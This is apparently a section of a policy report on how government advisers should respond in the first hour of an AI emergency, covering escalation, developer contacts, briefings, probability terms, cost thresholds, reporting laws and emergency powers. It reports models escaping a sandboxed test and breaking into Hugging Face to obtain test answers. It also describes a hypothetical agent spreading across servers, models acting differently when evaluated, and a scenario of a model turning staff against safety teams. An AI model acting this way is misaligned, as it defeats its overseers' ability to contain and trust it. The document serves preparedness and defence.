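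If advisers call the minister at a 20 per cent chance of an emergency, as many as four in five of their night calls could be false alarms. The minister should accept this in advance, because a minister who isn't expecting it will stop taking the calls seriously. Anyone in the response should be able to raise the level, but only the lead should be able to lower it, with a written reason.

Advisers also need to know which services depend on which AI systems. Shamir and colleagues report that national agencies in the European exercises had no baseline assessment of how exposed vital systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide which to protect first. A government can make this kind of assessment without waiting for an emergency.

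### Getting facts from the developer

In a typical virus outbreak, anyone with an infected computer can examine the malware. Marcus Hutchins, for example, analyzed WannaCry at home. The developer of an advanced AI model usually has the model itself and the record of what users asked it to do, and employs most of the people who understand it. CNAS describes technical expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in "a handful of companies".

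The lead adviser needs the phone number of an engineer who is on call day and night, can see the system's logs and can switch it off. The developer needs the adviser's number too. The adviser should ask what task the system had, which passwords it holds, where else it is running, and whether anyone has seen it stop or has only sent the command to stop it.

An adviser whose only source is the AI company may just repeat the company's account, and the company may not know what has happened. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two models in an environment with no internet access. The models found a way out, worked out that the answers to the test were on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, and broke into it. CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026) concludes from the available evidence that OpenAI did not know until about a week later,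 when Hugging Face described the attack publicly. An official who phoned OpenAI during that week could have received a sincere but false assurance.

Someone independent of the developer has to check its claims. The victim's own logs are often the quickest check, but a government also needs staff who can read the developer's logs and test the model themselves. The US government's centre for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has a budget of roughly $10 million a year, according to CNAS. CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has about $88 million. In a 2025 report, CNAS estimated that a larger American centre would cost $59.2 million, including ten people to liaise with companies and other agencies.

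Testing has limits, because a model may behave differently when somebody is evaluating it. An independent check also takes time and could become a bottleneck, so the adviser shouldn't hold up a reversible step while waiting for one. The adviser can label a claim "developer's account, not yet checked" and send the briefing on time.

Inspectors already working inside the company could check faster. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, suggest placing government auditors in AI companies, as nuclear regulators place resident inspectors at power plants. They also propose a hotline staffed by people trained to recognise an AI emergency, regular interviews with developers' employees, and a unit responsible for alerting national security advisers.

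The United States has so far chosen to have AI companies hire their own auditors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to appoint external auditors by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for completing an audit. These auditors would be much more useful in an emergency if their contracts let them speak to the government without asking the company first.

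### A route for dissent

A lead adviser or a developer's management can be wrong. In one scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a new system alarms employees of an AI company, but they don't know whom in government to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. Somani and colleagues and CNAS recommend protecting employees who report such concerns.

Any technical expert working on the response should be able to give the deputy a short written objection. The deputy passes it to the minister within 15 minutes, and the lead may reply to it but not edit it. Leaders could pick whichever opinion suits them, and President Trump might have used a minority view in this way in December 2020. Asking dissenters for a probability and their evidence makes this harder, and also shows whether the disagreement affects the decision. For example, if the lead thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of disaster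 and the dissenter thinks 30 per cent, but disconnecting a server is worthwhile at anything above 5 per cent, both estimates justify disconnecting it and they can discuss the difference afterwards.

### The one-page briefing

Suppose that at 14:00 an operator at a government benefits agency notices that an AI agent, which normally processes claims, is creating accounts on servers it has no reason to use. At 14:12 the lead adviser orders the agency to disconnect the agent's servers. The minister's office receives this page at 14:20:

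| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Known | The agent created 14 accounts outside its task. The agency disconnected its servers at 14:12 and confirmed this at 14:15. |
| Not known | Whether the agent was trying to spread (we think a 10% chance) or following a faulty instruction. Whether the same thing is happening at the 11 other agencies that use it. |
| Decision needed, and by when | None now. By 15:00 you may need to decide whether to suspend the agent at all 11. |
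| Options | Suspend it everywhere: $6 million a day, reversible within an hour. Ask the agencies to watch for new accounts: almost free, but would not stop an agent that is spreading. |
| What would change our advice | The developer is comparing the agent's actions with its instructions and will finish at 14:40. If no instruction explains the accounts, we will advise suspension. |
| Disagreement | The agency's security analyst puts the chance of spreading at 30%. |

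Listing what is not known makes it harder to present an early count as final, as Amber Rudd did in 2017. The minister can see from the deadline whether there is time to ask questions. If the advice changes at 14:40, the minister will be expecting it and is less likely to conclude that the experts are confused.

A single page leaves out a lot, and a busy reader may treat its contents as more settled than they are. The page should state when it was written and when the next update is due. The lead should keep the most dangerous explanation separate from the most likely one, as the Pentagon did when it looked back on the Solar Sunrise break-ins of February 1998.

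### What "likely" means

The page gives a 10 per cent chance because words such as "unlikely" mean different things to different people. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates office, described an example in a 1964 essay. In 1951 his office had written that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". A State Department official asked what this meant, and was startled when Kent put the odds at 65 to 35 in favour. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

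Later experiments found the same problem in much larger groups. Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave sentences from United Nations climate reports to more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the probability words as closer to 50 per cent than the scientists meant, but interpreted them more accurately when the sentence also included the numbers.

American and British intelligence agencies have tried to solve this by defining their terms:

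| US term | US range | UK term | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 55–75% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

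The definitions help only if readers can see them as they read. Wintle and colleagues (2019) tested the American terms on 924 people online. Without a guide, readers' interpretations matched the official range 32 per cent of the time. Putting the range in brackets after the word raised this to 66 per cent, but a link to the table or a pop-up note made little difference. The participants were members of the public, not ministers, but Kent's colleagues were professionals and did no better.

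A probability word can lead to the wrong decision even when everyone understands it. On the American scale, the 10 per cent chance at the benefits agency is "very unlikely". Disconnecting the servers was the right decision, but most people who heard "very unlikely" would do nothing.

### The first hour in numbers

Suppose that disconnecting the agent's servers for the afternoon costs $2 million (C) in late payments and wasted staff time. If the agent really is spreading, disconnecting the servers now averts an extra loss of $40 million (D). If p is the probability that the alarm is true, leaving the servers connected has an expected cost of p × D. Disconnecting is cheaper when p × D is greater than C, which means p is greater than C/D. Here C/D is 2/40, or 5 per cent. The adviser's estimate of 10 per cent is twice that threshold.

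But the adviser could also wait 30 minutes for the developer's check. Suppose the check flags nine in ten real alarms and one in ten false ones. Of 100 alarms like this one, 10 would be real and 90 false. The check would flag nine real alarms and nine false ones, so a flagged alarm has a 50 per cent chance of being real. It would clear the other 82, only one of which would be real, so a cleared alarm has about a 1 per cent chance of being real, well below the threshold.

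The agent may do damage during the wait. Suppose it does $5 million of its $40 million of damage in that half-hour. Over 100 such alarms, the nine real ones that the check caught would cost $7 million each ($5 million in damage and $2 million for disconnecting). The one it missed would cost $40 million, and the nine false ones it flagged would cost $2 million each. The total is $121 million, or $1.21 million per alarm, which is less than the $2 million cost of disconnecting for the whole afternoon.

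A better option is to disconnect now and reconnect if the check clears the agent. If half an hour offline costs $400,000, this option costs $1.09 million on average.

| Choice at 14:10 | Average cost if waiting allows $5m of damage | Average cost if waiting allows $30m of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Never disconnect | $4.00m | $4.00m |
| Disconnect for the afternoon | $2.00m | $2.00m |
| Wait for the check, then decide | $1.21m | $3.46m |
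| Disconnect now, reconnect if the check clears it | $1.09m | $1.09m |

Waiting is better than going offline for the afternoon only if the agent would do less than about $14 million of damage in the half-hour. Nobody is likely to know at 14:10 whether the damage would stay below that. The cost of the reversible step doesn't depend on how fast the agent works, so the adviser should have the authority to take it alone.

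In this example, the check flags the agent at 14:40. The probability is now 50 per cent, and the same agent runs at 11 other agencies, so the incident moves to level 3. The lead calls the minister, who has 20 minutes to decide whether to suspend the agent everywhere.

### Where the formula fails

D must be the loss that the action would prevent. If the agent has probably copied itself elsewhere, disconnecting one set of servers might prevent only half the damage. D would then fall to $20 million and the threshold would double to 10 per cent, so the adviser's estimate would no longer clearly justify acting.

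The formula also produces absurd results when the possible loss is enormous. If D is $40 billion, the threshold is one in 20,000, and almost any rumour would justify a shutdown. Nobody can tell a probability of one in 20,000 from one in a million during a crisis. When the possible loss is this large, it makes more sense to take inexpensive, reversible steps on weak evidence and require better evidence for steps that would themselves do serious harm.

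An adviser who acts whenever the chance is exactly 5 per cent will act needlessly 19 times out of 20. After several needless shutdowns, operators may start ignoring the orders, and the formula leaves out that harm unless somebody adds it to C. The formula also treats all losses as money belonging to one owner. If disconnecting a system would protect a company's data but delay treatment for some patients, the minister has to weigh those interests openly.

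### When the AI can affect the advice

Unlike WannaCry, an AI agent with access to an office network might be able to read an organisation's emails and respond to its plans, so the advisers should use only the backup channel to discuss how to stop it. Disconnecting the agent could also prompt it to use another route, which would change the size of the loss. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger, which is a reason to act early.

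The experts' own tools may be unreliable or unavailable. Security analysts now use AI models to search logs and explain unfamiliar code. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) reports that Hugging Face could not use the most advanced models from OpenAI or Anthropic to analyse the July attack, because the companies restrict access to them. Advisers should arrange access for defenders in advance and keep a capable model on machines they control. They should not use the model under suspicion, or a closely related one, to summarise the evidence or draft the briefing, and a person should read some of the raw logs.

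The same essay argues that attempts to control AI, including kill switches, are futile because anyone can run a capable open model on their own computer. In an emergency involving such a model, the developer's phone number would be of little use, and advisers would have to concentrate on protecting likely victims. But the argument is weaker for a single agent running on its developer's servers, because the developer can still switch it off.

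The most worrying possibility is that an AI system influences the people who advise on it. In the scenario by Wasil and colleagues, a model wins employees' trust with useful scientific ideas, then helps its allies argue that the company should ignore the safety staff. No government is publicly known to have faced this in a real emergency, but the possibility is a good reason to have independent checks and a way to dissent without going through the company.

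### Reporting duties

The laws in force in late 2026 are mostly about reporting incidents, and their deadlines are too long for the first hour.

| Place | What AI developers must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California | Report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours, under a law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
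| European Union | Report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, lists these three places, but not Britain, as requiring AI incident reports. Britain's 2018 network security regulations gave operators of essential services 72 hours to report a serious incident, but that duty falls on the affected operator, not the developer.

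Faster reporting would still have helped in the Medicare case. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, but the company didn't write until 10 September. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, and a 15-day rule by 27 August. However, a deadline that starts when the developer discovers an incident doesn't shorten the weeks before discovery.

American federal law imposed no general duty of this kind. President Trump's June order on voluntary testing told agencies to decide how strong a model's hacking abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model", according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reported that the order rules out using the testing to create a mandatory licence. CNAS wants the White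 House to extend the process to models that companies use only internally, such as those involved in the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents.

In October the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification". Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches and other problems. This system could become the direct line that advisers need. The task force's 120 days end in February 2027. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, described that as a short time for "extremely thorny questions".

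Congress was considering stricter rules. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office, describes a bill that would make developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce. The July version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have set a 72-hour deadline, compared with 15 days in an earlier proposal. Three of its four reporting triggers did not require any harm to have occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. That is sensible, because a report that arrives before the harm gives advisers something to act on.

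### Emergency powers

Reporting laws don't establish who can stop an AI system. The Future Society writes that "no federal plan governs what happens" in the United States when a system crosses a dangerous threshold. CNAS's 2025 report lists existing American powers, and each has a gap. CISA's directives bind civilian agencies but not an AI developer. The president can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act only against a threat that comes largely from abroad, which might exclude an accident at a California company. The Defense Production Act gives the president broad power over industry, but its main provisions had expired when CNAS was writing in November 2025.

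CNAS therefore recommends playbooks that set out which powers the government can use for each kind of AI risk and how to keep decision makers informed. Somebody has to keep the playbooks up to date so that lawyers don't first learn during an emergency that a power has lapsed.

The SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress that its sponsors released as a draft in December 2026, would fill part of the gap. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its provisions would take 18 months to take effect.

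In the EU, the AI Act allows the Commission to make a developer restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The procedure is more useful against a continuing danger than against an agent that is spreading that afternoon. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations when existing law may not be enough. As a safeguard, the regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. Drafting them would probably take longer than the first hour of an emergency. In all three places, the fastest lawful step may be for a public agency to switch off the AI systems it uses. This needs no emergency power if the agency's contract allows it and a named official has permission to do it.
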